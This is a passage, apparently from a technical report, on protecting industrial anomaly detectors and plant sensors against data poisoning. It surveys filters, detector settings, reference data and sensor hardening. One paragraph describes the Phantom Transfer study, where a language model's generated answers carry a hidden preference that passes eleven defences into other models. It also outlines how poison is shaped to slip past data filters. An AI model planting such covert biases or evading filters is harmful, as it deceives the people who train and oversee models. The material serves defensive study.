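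In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017) test whole groups of records. They use provenance, a record of where data came from and what happened to it, to group the data by device, firmware version or user account. If the model performs better without a group, they remove it. The method needs provenance that an attacker can't forge, and it assumes the attacker controls only some of the sources.

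In one series of tests on artificial data, an attacker controlled 20 per cent of the devices. The model was right 62 per cent of the time without a defence, 73 per cent with the provenance filter and 93 per cent with all the poisoned data removed. When the attacker controlled only 10 per cent of the devices, filtering lowered accuracy from 86 to 83 per cent, presumably because it discarded useful data. In another test, the filter began to help only with at least 120 records in the trusted set and worked nearly perfectly with 280.

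Baracaldo and colleagues also describe a version for plants that have no trusted data. They split every group's records between training and test data. When they evaluate a group, they remove its records from both sets so that a dishonest source cannot influence the evaluation of its own data. In their small demonstration, removing the poison only from the training data appeared to lower accuracy from 82 to 78 per cent, because the test data still contained false labels. Removing it from both sets raised accuracy to 93 per cent and identified its source. They left a fuller evaluation of this version, and of sources that collude, to later work.

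A plant would have to adapt the method, because each transmitter supplies one column of the training table rather than a set of complete records. Engineers could group records by week, import job or the period between two calibrations of a transmitter. If the model recognises dangerous events better when trained without the records made since a transmitter's May calibration, somebody should check that transmitter.

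Holding new data back before training gives these tests more data to examine. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new data until there are enough to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably, for example for 24 hours, before the detector learns from them. A day of web traffic contains many separate requests, but a day's 86,400 records from a water plant cover perhaps only ten cycles of a tank filling and emptying, so a plant may need to wait for weeks. Waiting also gives staff time to find a tampered transmitter. If they have a 10 per cent chance of finding it each week, an eight-week delay gives them a 57 per cent chance of finding it before the model trains on its readings. But the detector is then always eight weeks behind any real change in the process.

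### Defences tested on an industrial detector

Kravchik and colleagues measured three defences that change the detector itself. The detector's own alerts act as the filter here.

When the team halved the detection threshold from 0.2 to 0.1, the attacker needed more poison and several attacks failed, including most attempts to hide the slowly falling level in the third-stage tank. The team found that the threshold could go as low as 0.05 without causing false alarms on SWaT. However, SWaT covers only eleven days, and a plant that kept the threshold at 0.05 while the raw water changed with the seasons could get many more alarms.

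The team reports that longer sequences, which usually forced the attacker to supply more samples, lowered the detection score by 2 to 4 per cent. The loss in the paper's F1 scores is slightly smaller, at about 2 to 3 per cent, from 0.846 for single time steps to between 0.824 and 0.831 for sequences of 10 to 40 steps. For most plants this would be a small loss for the protection gained.

The third defence runs two detectors together, one on short sequences and one on long ones, and either can raise an alert. On artificial waves, the attacker needed eight poisoned samples to hide an attack from the short-sequence detector, five to hide it from the long-sequence detector, and 62 to hide it from both. For a slightly smaller attack, the numbers were five, three and 12.

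The original training set was as long as ten of these samples, so the attacker had to supply 62 poisoned samples, more than six times the amount of honest data. This would take over five years at a plant that retrains monthly and receives one poisoned sample each time, or two months if it retrains nightly. The attack still succeeded eventually, and the team tested the two detectors together only on artificial waves. Two detectors may also raise up to twice as many false alarms as one, although the researchers didn't measure this.

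### Attacks designed around the filter

Koh and colleagues found that the poisoning attacks existing at the time failed against all their filters. They then designed attacks to get past those filters. Against filters that react to a few points, such as k-NN, they placed the poisoned records close together so that each made the others look normal. Against less sensitive filters, such as L2, they searched for the most damaging records that the filter would still accept.

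In one study, adding 3 per cent poisoned data raised a spam filter's error rate from 3 to 24 per cent. For a model that judged whether film reviews were favourable, error rose from 12 to 29 per cent. The attacker knew the clean data, the test data and the training method, which is more than most intruders at a plant would know. The models were also simple, separating two classes with a straight boundary. Still, the result explains why a data filter can work well on faults and badly on attacks. Faults tend to occur independently, while an attacker can coordinate false records.

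Filters and attacks continue to adapt to each other. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes how, once a defence looks for a particular feature, a more advanced attacker can add a constraint that suppresses that feature. The defender also has to decide how much data to remove without knowing how much is poisoned.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) provides the most extreme example of poisoned data that survives filtering. The researchers instructed a language model to favour a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom, while it wrote short answers to everyday prompts. They then removed every answer in which they could detect the preference, but other models trained on the remaining answers still picked it up. They tried eleven defences on the data, including having another model rewrite every answer and giving a filter an exact description of the attack, but none reliably stopped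 it. A classifier trained on known poisoned answers identified the correct source out of five only about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

This matters to a plant that fine-tunes a maintenance assistant on text it has bought or had another model generate. It probably matters less for a few false work orders, because the main datasets consisted entirely of poisoned answers and the attack's strength depended on the poisoned share, unlike that of the 250-document backdoor. No one appears to have shown a similar attack using tank-level data. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance and checks on the data with audits of the finished model, although their audits found only some of the attacks and did worse when the preference had a secret trigger.

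Other recent results are better for the defender. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, compare new images with a small set that experts have verified, including some confirmed as poisoned. Against three kinds of attack without triggers, the method found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images and discarded less than 2 per cent of the training data. These were existing attacks, so one designed to evade the method might do better. Still, the experiment gives plants a reason to keep confirmed false readings after an incident, clearly labelled and outside the training set, instead of deleting them.

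### Strict filters and real drift

A stricter filter also rejects more genuine data. Suppose a filter rejects any level reading that differs from a reference value by more than a tolerance $T$. Genuine readings are normally distributed around the reference with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 5 mm. An attacker who controls the transmitter can report values up to $T$ away from the reference without being rejected.

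| Tolerance, and room left to the attacker | Honest readings rejected without drift | Honest readings rejected after 10 mm of drift |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 32% | 84% |
| 10 mm | 4.6% | 50% |
| 15 mm | 0.3% | 16% |
| 20 mm | Under 0.01% | 2.3% |

If honest readings have drifted by $d$ and the plant is willing to reject those more than $z$ standard deviations above their new average, it needs a tolerance of

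$$T = d + z\sigma.$$

For each millimetre of drift $d$ that the filter has to tolerate, an attacker can alter a measurement by another millimetre without being detected. More accurate sensors reduce this margin by lowering the measurement noise $\sigma$, but they don't reduce $d$.

Kloft and Laskov's limit on false alarms involves the same trade-off. If a plant raises the limit from 0.5 to 5 per cent because its process drifts, an attacker with 5 per cent of the records can expect to shift the model by up to 0.108 radii instead of 0.058.

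Many plants would avoid this problem by comparing each month's data with the month before, since a process seldom drifts much in a month. Gradual poisoning passes this check. With a tolerance of 15 mm, an attacker can shift the average by almost 15 mm every month, or almost 180 mm in a year.

Tests of each batch's effect on the model can also miss an attack spread over many batches. Suppose the detector raises an alert when its error exceeds 0.2, and its error on a simulated overflow is 0.35. The plant rejects any month of data that lowers this error by more than 0.03. An attacker who lowers it by 0.02 a month passes every test, and after eight months the error is 0.19, too low for the overflow to raise an alert. If the plant instead compares every new model with the original 0.35 and allows a total fall of 0.05, it stops the attack in the third month, when the total fall would reach 0.06.

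A fixed reference limits the total shift, but it also rejects more legitimate data as the plant ages. The sensible compromise is to use both short-term and long-term comparisons and have an engineer investigate readings that fail the long-term one. If the tank level has moved by 20 mm since last year, for example, the engineer can measure the tank by hand and look for an explanation, such as a new pump or a recalibration. The plant updates the reference if the engineer finds an explanation and otherwise keeps the readings out of training.

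### Keeping the reference clean

Permission to update the reference is a powerful form of write access, because someone who can change the reference can make the filter accept false readings or reject accurate ones without editing the training data.

*META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested how a little poison affects five defences that rely on a reference set of examples assumed to be clean. One of them, a detector of poisoned images, used a reference set of 100 examples. It found 99.95 per cent of the poison when all 100 were clean, but 3.11 per cent when one was poisoned, far worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The other four defences also got much worse with a small amount of poison in the reference set, though not always from a single example.

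The five filters that Koh and colleagues tested each calculate what is normal from the same data they are supposed to clean, including the poisoned data, with no separate reference. A plant that compares new readings with last month's accepted readings has much the same problem, because any poisoned readings that passed the filter last month are now part of the standard.

Having people check the reference by eye isn't enough either. Han and colleagues report that professional annotators in Zeng's study missed over 86 per cent of the poisoned images that had small alterations but correct labels. They were much better at noticing wrong labels. An engineer would similarly have a good chance of spotting an overflow labelled as normal operation, but a level that is 5 mm too high looks like any other level on a chart.

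Zeng and colleagues automated the search for a clean subset. Their program splits the data so that a model trained on one part performs as badly as possible on the other, on the theory that poisoned data follow a different pattern from clean data. In tests on images, it selected entirely clean subsets under a wide range of attacks. At a waterworks, summer and winter data also follow different patterns, so the program might keep the winter data and discard clean summer data.

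A plant can produce its own reference data more easily than someone who collects images from the internet. Staff can record a supervised period in which they measure tank levels by hand and log every valve and pump they operate. The recording should cover the plant's different operating conditions, since Han and colleagues found that the spread of verified clean examples across categories mattered more than their number. By the same reasoning, a few verified hours with each pump in each season may be more useful than a week of one routine.

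The plant should restrict access to this reference as strictly as to its test data, and keep every earlier version. Then, even if an attacker persuades an engineer to accept a false explanation for a 20 mm shift, a comparison with the reference from two years ago can still reveal the shift.

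## Protecting the sensors themselves

Account permissions and signed records don't stop a false reading that starts at the sensor, so the plant has to protect the sensor too.

### How a reading goes wrong without an account

An intruder can warm or shade a sensor, change its settings, feed false values into its cable or radio link, or swap two transmitters so that each tank's readings are recorded as the other's.

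Other attacks disturb the sensor's electronics. A sensor turns a physical quantity into a small voltage or current, and a converter turns that into a number. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, 2019) explains how sound, light or radio waves can interfere with this conversion so that the number no longer matches the quantity. For example, a wire inside the device may pick up radio signals like an antenna. Cryptography can protect the resulting number but can't authenticate the voltage or current it came from.

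*Sensor Security* (2022), a survey, finds that almost all defences against attacks on sensors are ad hoc, so a plant can't simply buy a standard one. When it was published, researchers had publicly demonstrated these attacks only in laboratories, on devices such as drones, medical implants and cameras.

Interference is also an awkward way to poison a model. *A Framework for Evaluating Security in the Presence of Signal Injection Attacks* (Giechaskiel, Zhang and Rasmussen, 2019) distinguishes attackers who can only disrupt a reading from those who can make the sensor report a signal of their choice. Gradual poisoning needs the second ability, and the attacker would probably have to keep equipment near the sensor for weeks or months.

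Somebody who changes a transmitter's settings can falsify its readings without leaving any equipment attached. Many transmitters report a level as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps (mA). Suppose 4 mA means an empty tank and 20 mA means 1,500 mm, so the transmitter sends 12 mA at 750 mm. If somebody changes its upper setting to 1,600 mm, it sends 11.5 mA at the same level. The PLC is still set to 1,500 mm, so it records 703 mm. Every later reading is about 6 per cent too low until somebody checks the transmitter against a known level and corrects the setting.

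### What each protection stops

No single protection covers all these routes.

| Protection | What it stops or reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Locked enclosures and tamper seals | Quick replacement or reconfiguration; a broken seal reveals entry | People with keys, and interference from outside |
| Write-protect switch | Changes to settings over the network or with a handheld tool | Replacement, false signals on the cable, anyone who opens the housing |
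| Control of handheld tools | Misuse of the plant's own tools | A tool that an intruder brings |
| Protected cabling | False values fed into the cable | Anything that happens at the sensor |
| Authenticated radio link | False messages sent over the air | False measurements and stolen keys |
| Shielding and filtering | Much electrical interference | Warming, shading and changed settings |
| Calibration records | Wrong settings and slow errors, after the fact | Tampering that somebody undoes before the check |
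| Cameras and patrols | Visitors with no reason to be there | Staff and contractors who do have a reason |

Write-protect switches have the best test results. In 2020, the LOGIIC consortium, in which oil and gas companies work with the US Department of Homeland Security, tested transmitters, valve controls and gas detectors (Tinnel and Lindqvist, 2021, *Project 12 Safety Instrumentation Final Report*). The testers took over the computer that manages the instruments and tried to change their settings from there. Most of these instruments receive commands through HART, a protocol that adds digital messages to the analogue signal on the same pair of wires.

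None of the nine instruments checked who had sent a command. The testers got past every password and software lock, partly because the passcodes were short and the instruments allowed unlimited guesses, but they could not get past a hardware switch. Tinnel and Cochrane add in *Getting to the HART of the Matter* that a few maintenance commands still worked on protected devices. Only a third of the instruments had hardware switches, though nine is too small a sample to estimate the share across the industry.

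The next best protection was to block commands at the safety controller, which sits between the management computer and the instruments. All four controllers could block the standard commands for changing settings. Three could also block commands specific to one type of instrument, but operators then lost some status information from their screens, so plants seldom use this option.

The LOGIIC testers had no physical access to the installed instruments, but someone standing beside a transmitter can open it and move the switch. According to Yokogawa, moving the switch on its pressure transmitters requires cutting the power and removing a cover, which the plant can secure with bolts. The power cut should leave a gap in the readings, so an alarm for lost signals makes the switch more useful.

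A plant also has to turn write protection on. According to the manual for ABB's *TTH300 Head-Mount Temperature Transmitter*, it is off by default unless the customer orders otherwise. Newer HART versions of this transmitter have no hardware switches. Staff set the write protection with buttons on the display, a tool or a HART command, so buyers can't assume that a newer transmitter is harder to reconfigure.

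A plant can detect some false readings from a flag that the transmitter sets. For calibration, a technician can put a HART transmitter into a mode in which it sends a fixed current whatever the real level is. The LOGIIC testers used the same mode to send false values. In that mode the transmitter also sets a digital flag to show that its analogue signal is unreliable, and Dragos' *Safety Instruments Testing* notes that the testers never found a way to suppress it. Dragos suggests that the safety controller shut the process down when the flag appears. For training data, it is enough to store the flag with each reading and leave out the flagged rows. This requires an input card that can read HART data, and it doesn't detect a changed range, which sets no flag.

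Handheld configuration tools produce no network traffic, so network monitoring can't detect their use. Locking away the plant's own tools and recording who borrows them mainly prevents mistakes and misuse by staff. To detect changes made with any tool, the plant has to read each transmitter's settings regularly and compare them with an approved list. That list may be unreliable. UL's *How secure are your smart field instruments* (2022) warns of patchy change management and says that data from smart instruments almost always contain inconsistencies. A plant that starts comparing settings will probably spend the first months correcting its records.

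Sensor cables need a disconnection alarm as well as a conduit. Ahmed, Mathur and Ochoa (2017) report in *NoiSense* that cutting a sensor's wire on a water treatment testbed raised no alarm by default. This is easy to fix with a 4–20 mA signal, because a broken wire carries no current, while an empty tank still gives 4 mA. But an attacker who connects a device that supplies a plausible current would interrupt the signal only briefly.

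Radio links can use keys to authenticate each message, but the products may have flaws. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Vulnerabilities discovered in automation and control systems* reported in 2016 that the security company Applied Risk had found weaknesses in several products using WirelessHART, the radio version of HART. Before installing hundreds of radio devices, a plant should therefore ask how it would update them.

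Shielding keeps interference away from the wires, and a filter removes signals that change faster than the real quantity can. A tank level changes slowly, so its filter can be strict. The filter has to come before the analog-to-digital converter because, as Giechaskiel and Rasmussen explain, converters can turn a fast signal into what looks like a slow change, and software can't then tell it from a real one.

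Calibration records help only if technicians write down the error before they correct it. An entry of just "calibrated, passed" hides any error they found. If a transmitter was correct in January and reads 20 mm high in June, any reading in between may be wrong, and the plant should keep those months out of training until someone finds out which readings are affected.

Patrols are unlikely to catch anyone tampering with a sensor, because a guard who spends one hour a week at a site is there for 0.6 per cent of the time. Numbered seals make patrols more useful. A guard who compares the seal numbers with the recorded ones can see that somebody opened a housing, even if it happened three days earlier.

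### Proving that a reading came from the right sensor

A sensor with a secret key can sign each reading, as the gateway computer did for stored data. Readings from a replacement sensor without the key, or from a device spliced into the cable, then fail the signature check. If someone changed a genuine sensor's range, its readings would still pass.

Joe Weiss, an engineer and control system security consultant, writes in Control Global's *What does the lack of cybersecurity in Level 0 devices mean* (2025) that process sensors and actuators still lack authentication by design. He cites a study in which a modern safety pressure transmitter failed most of the requirements in the relevant part of the IEC 62443 standards. He also quotes Sinclair Koelemij, a retired Honeywell engineer, who expects safety-critical sensors to lack meaningful built-in security for decades.

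Electrical power is one obstacle to securing instruments. Where explosive vapours are present, a device must use very little power to avoid causing a spark, and Industrial Cyber's *Intelligent Field Device (IFD) security* explains that this limits the processing a transmitter can do. Securing instruments with a network connection may still take less than decades. The FieldComm Group, which maintains HART, has published guidance for manufacturers on adding security to HART over internet-type networks. A plant can ask for this security when it buys new instruments, but its old analogue transmitters may stay in service for many years.

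Ahmed, Mathur and Ochoa tried to identify sensors without modifying them. Tiny differences in manufacture give each sensor its own pattern of noise, the small fluctuations in its readings when the true value is steady. They split the readings into two-minute stretches, calculated eight features of the noise in each, such as its spread, and trained a classifier to identify the sensor from these features. They tested 44 sensors, 23 of them cheap ultrasonic ones and the rest from two water testbeds.

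| Sensors | Number | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial ultrasonic level sensors | 3 | 90% |
| Pressure transmitters | 8 | 92.5% |
| Flow meters (two groups of four) | 8 | 96% and 98.2% |
| Radar level sensors | 2 | 99% |
| Cheap ultrasonic sensors, larger batch | 15 | 97.65% |

The level sensors' patterns remained usable over six months and after the researchers moved the sensors to other tanks. The percentages need careful interpretation because a random guess between two radar sensors is right half the time. The percentages also measure how well the classifier tells known sensors apart, which is easier than detecting a replacement it wasn't trained on.

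Even 90 per cent accuracy would cause too many false alarms if every error raised one. Checking one sensor every two minutes means 720 checks a day, of which 72 would wrongly reject a genuine sensor. Waiting for five failures in a row would reduce this to about one false alarm in five months if errors were independent. Errors probably cluster, for example on hot days, so the improvement would be smaller. The ten-minute wait hardly matters against an attack that takes weeks.

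The original method needs still water in the tank, because sloshing hides the sensor's own noise. *Noise matters* (Ahmed, Zhou and Mathur, 2018) uses a model of the process to separate expected changes from noise, so the check can run during normal operation. The check identified sensors on SWaT with up to 98 per cent accuracy and detected a range of attacks.

An attacker who replays old readings also replays their noise, and one who has learned the noise pattern can add it to false values. Changing a genuine transmitter's range by 6 per cent changes the size of its noise by about 6 per cent, which the check could easily miss. The fingerprint is itself a learned model that somebody has to retrain whenever a technician installs a new sensor, and anyone with permission to retrain it can make a malicious sensor pass as genuine.

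PyCRA, a method by Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2016), tests the signal that a sensor receives. It works only for active sensors, which send out a signal and measure what comes back, as an ultrasonic level transmitter does. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* describes the steps:

1. At a random moment, the sensor stops transmitting.
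2. The returning signal should die away at a known rate.
3. If a signal continues, something else is transmitting, and the sensor raises an alarm.

An attacker can try to stop transmitting as soon as the sensor does, but physical equipment takes time to switch off. The team tested PyCRA in over 30 experiments on a magnetic sensor that measures how fast a toothed wheel turns. At 10,000 measurements a second, PyCRA reliably detected attackers who needed at least 0.5 to 0.7 milliseconds to react. At 30,000 a second, it reliably detected those who needed at least 0.1 to 0.2 milliseconds.

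The sensor can also make the end of the silence harder to notice by starting again with a weaker signal. Reducing the signal's strength by a factor of $\beta$ makes an attacker take $\beta^2$ times as long to notice, so a signal at one-third strength gives nine times the delay. An attacker who guesses too early transmits during the silence. If the chance of this is $\alpha$ each time, the chance of detection after $K$ silences is at least

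$$1-(1-\alpha)^K.$$

With $\alpha$ at 1 per cent, 300 silences give a 95 per cent chance of detection. A plant could run that many in an afternoon, long before a gradual attack had changed the training data much.

In *Sampling Race* (August 2016), however, Shin, Son and colleagues completely bypassed PyCRA's authentication on a medical drop counter using a cheap microcontroller and a few simple components. They concluded that no robust, general defence against this kind of attack existed.

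PyCRA is also designed for attackers who can't touch the sensor or alter what it measures. Temperature changes and ageing make its predictions less accurate, and it can't protect a thermometer, which sends out no signal. Even if it worked perfectly, PyCRA would add little protection for training data, because a poisoner would be more likely to change a transmitter's settings than to transmit false echoes for months. Neither PyCRA nor noise fingerprinting seems to be in routine use in plants.

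### Duplicate sensors and different sensors

Kravchik and colleagues object that an attacker can falsify redundant sensors together, which is convincing for two identical transmitters on the same tank. Identical sensors may not even fully protect against faults. Control Global's *The Gap in ICS Cyber Security* describes research from around 1990 that found undetectable failures with a common cause in pressure, level and flow sensors used for nuclear safety.

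The argument is weaker for sensors that have less in common. Suppose a water tank has an ultrasonic transmitter on its roof and a pressure transmitter from another maker in a locked pump room, with its own cable to a different PLC. Water 700 mm deep exerts a pressure of about 6.9 kilopascals (kPa) at the bottom of the tank. If the ultrasonic transmitter reports 700 mm and the pressure transmitter reports 8.3 kPa, which corresponds to about 850 mm, at least one of them is wrong.

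| What the attacker does | Two identical sensors side by side | Two different sensors, placed and wired separately |
|---|---|---|
| Opens one enclosure | Can falsify both | Can falsify one |
| Interferes with ultrasonic signals | Can falsify both | Can falsify one |
| Uses a flaw in one maker's product | Can falsify both | Can falsify one |
| Steals a login that can configure every transmitter | Can falsify both | Can falsify both |
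| Runs the pumps oddly | Both report the truth | Both report the truth |

The stolen login shows that using different hardware for the two sensors isn't enough. If the same contractor configures both from the same laptop, that contractor can make them report the same false level. Hardware write protection on at least one sensor would prevent anyone from doing this remotely.

In an invented example, an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of reaching one sensor and then a 90 per cent chance of reaching its duplicate, so the chance of falsifying both is 9 per cent. If putting the duplicate in a different locked room lowers the second chance to 20 per cent, the chance of falsifying both falls to 2 per cent.

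Voting can undo this advantage. If two sensors are identical and a third is different, an attacker who falsifies the identical pair outvotes the third. A controller needs a value even when the sensors disagree, because the pump must either run or stop. Training is less urgent, so the plant can leave out every row in which the sensors disagree and send a technician to find out why.

The plant should make this comparison outside the detector, using a fixed rule such as a maximum difference of 20 mm. Kravchik and colleagues showed that a detector can learn to accept false readings even when it monitors related signals, whereas a fixed rule does not learn. The rule also catches a constant error, which a water balance misses, but an attacker can still hide an error smaller than the allowed difference. The case for different sensors rests mainly on reasoning like this because the poisoning experiments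 on SWaT did not test them.

### A fenced plant and a pipeline

Regulation does little to help plants decide what to buy. In Control Global's *Cybersecurity regulations assume a security posture for Level 0 devices*, Weiss lists rules that don't explicitly address process sensors, including the European Union's NIS2 directive on network security and US Coast Guard standards. He also finds that NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* lacks adequate measures for older sensors.

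Physical security costs more per transmitter when the transmitters are spread across many sites. In a hypothetical example, two operators have 200 transmitters each, and a fence, lights and monitored cameras cost $50,000 a site. The first operator has all its transmitters in one fenced plant with a guarded gate, so it pays $250 per transmitter. The second has a 500-kilometre pipeline with four transmitters at each of 50 unattended sites, about ten kilometres apart, so it pays $12,500 per transmitter. According to Ahmed, Mathur and Ochoa, an industrial sensor typically costs a few thousand dollars, so for the price of guarding all its sites, the pipeline operator could buy a second sensor of a different type for each transmitter, at least before installation costs.

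Most people who can touch a transmitter at the fenced plant are allowed to be there, so a higher fence would add little protection. The plant should first turn on the transmitters' write-protect switches, which technicians can do during the next round of calibration at almost no extra cost. They can record each transmitter's settings on the same visit. After that, the plant should add a different type of sensor at the few tanks where a false level reading could do the most harm.

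A separate network for sensor readings could come later. Dale Peterson's *Part 1* (2021) suggests monitoring perhaps 5 per cent of sensors this way, or ten at this plant. He expects the best choice to be sensors that are spread across the process and have readings related to serious events, rather than simply the most critical ones. In the podcast version, on Unsolicited Response, he says the cost of a second network is hard to justify for the devices least exposed to cyber attackers. That seems right for this plant, which is fenced and hasn't yet used the switches it already owns.

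Strangers as well as staff could tamper with the pipeline's transmitters. The operator should turn on write protection here too, but should first buy good locks and a contact on each door that reports when it opens. A crew might take two hours to arrive, which is far too long to stop an intruder who needs ten minutes. The operator can still protect the model by holding back all readings from that site from the moment the door opened until a technician has checked the transmitters.

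Routine visits can also reveal tampering before the model trains on the affected readings. A crew that inspects two sites each working day reaches every site once in five weeks. If the operator waits six weeks before training on new data, the crew will have inspected each transmitter since it produced the readings. An intruder could restore the old settings before the visit, so the crew also needs to check the door records and numbered seals.

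The distance between sites also makes the pipeline's readings harder to falsify consistently. On a level stretch with steady flow, the pressure at one site should be about halfway between the pressures at its neighbours. If the operator allows a difference of 0.2 bar from that midpoint, an attacker at one site can hide an error of only 0.2 bar. To hide an error of 2 bar, the attacker would have to falsify readings at seven or more consecutive sites, spread over at least 60 kilometres.

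This protection is lost if all 50 radio links use the same key, because someone who opens one radio could then send false pressure readings for the whole line. The operator should give each site its own key before buying more sensors. Cameras can wait, except at sites where the door contacts keep recording unexplained visits.
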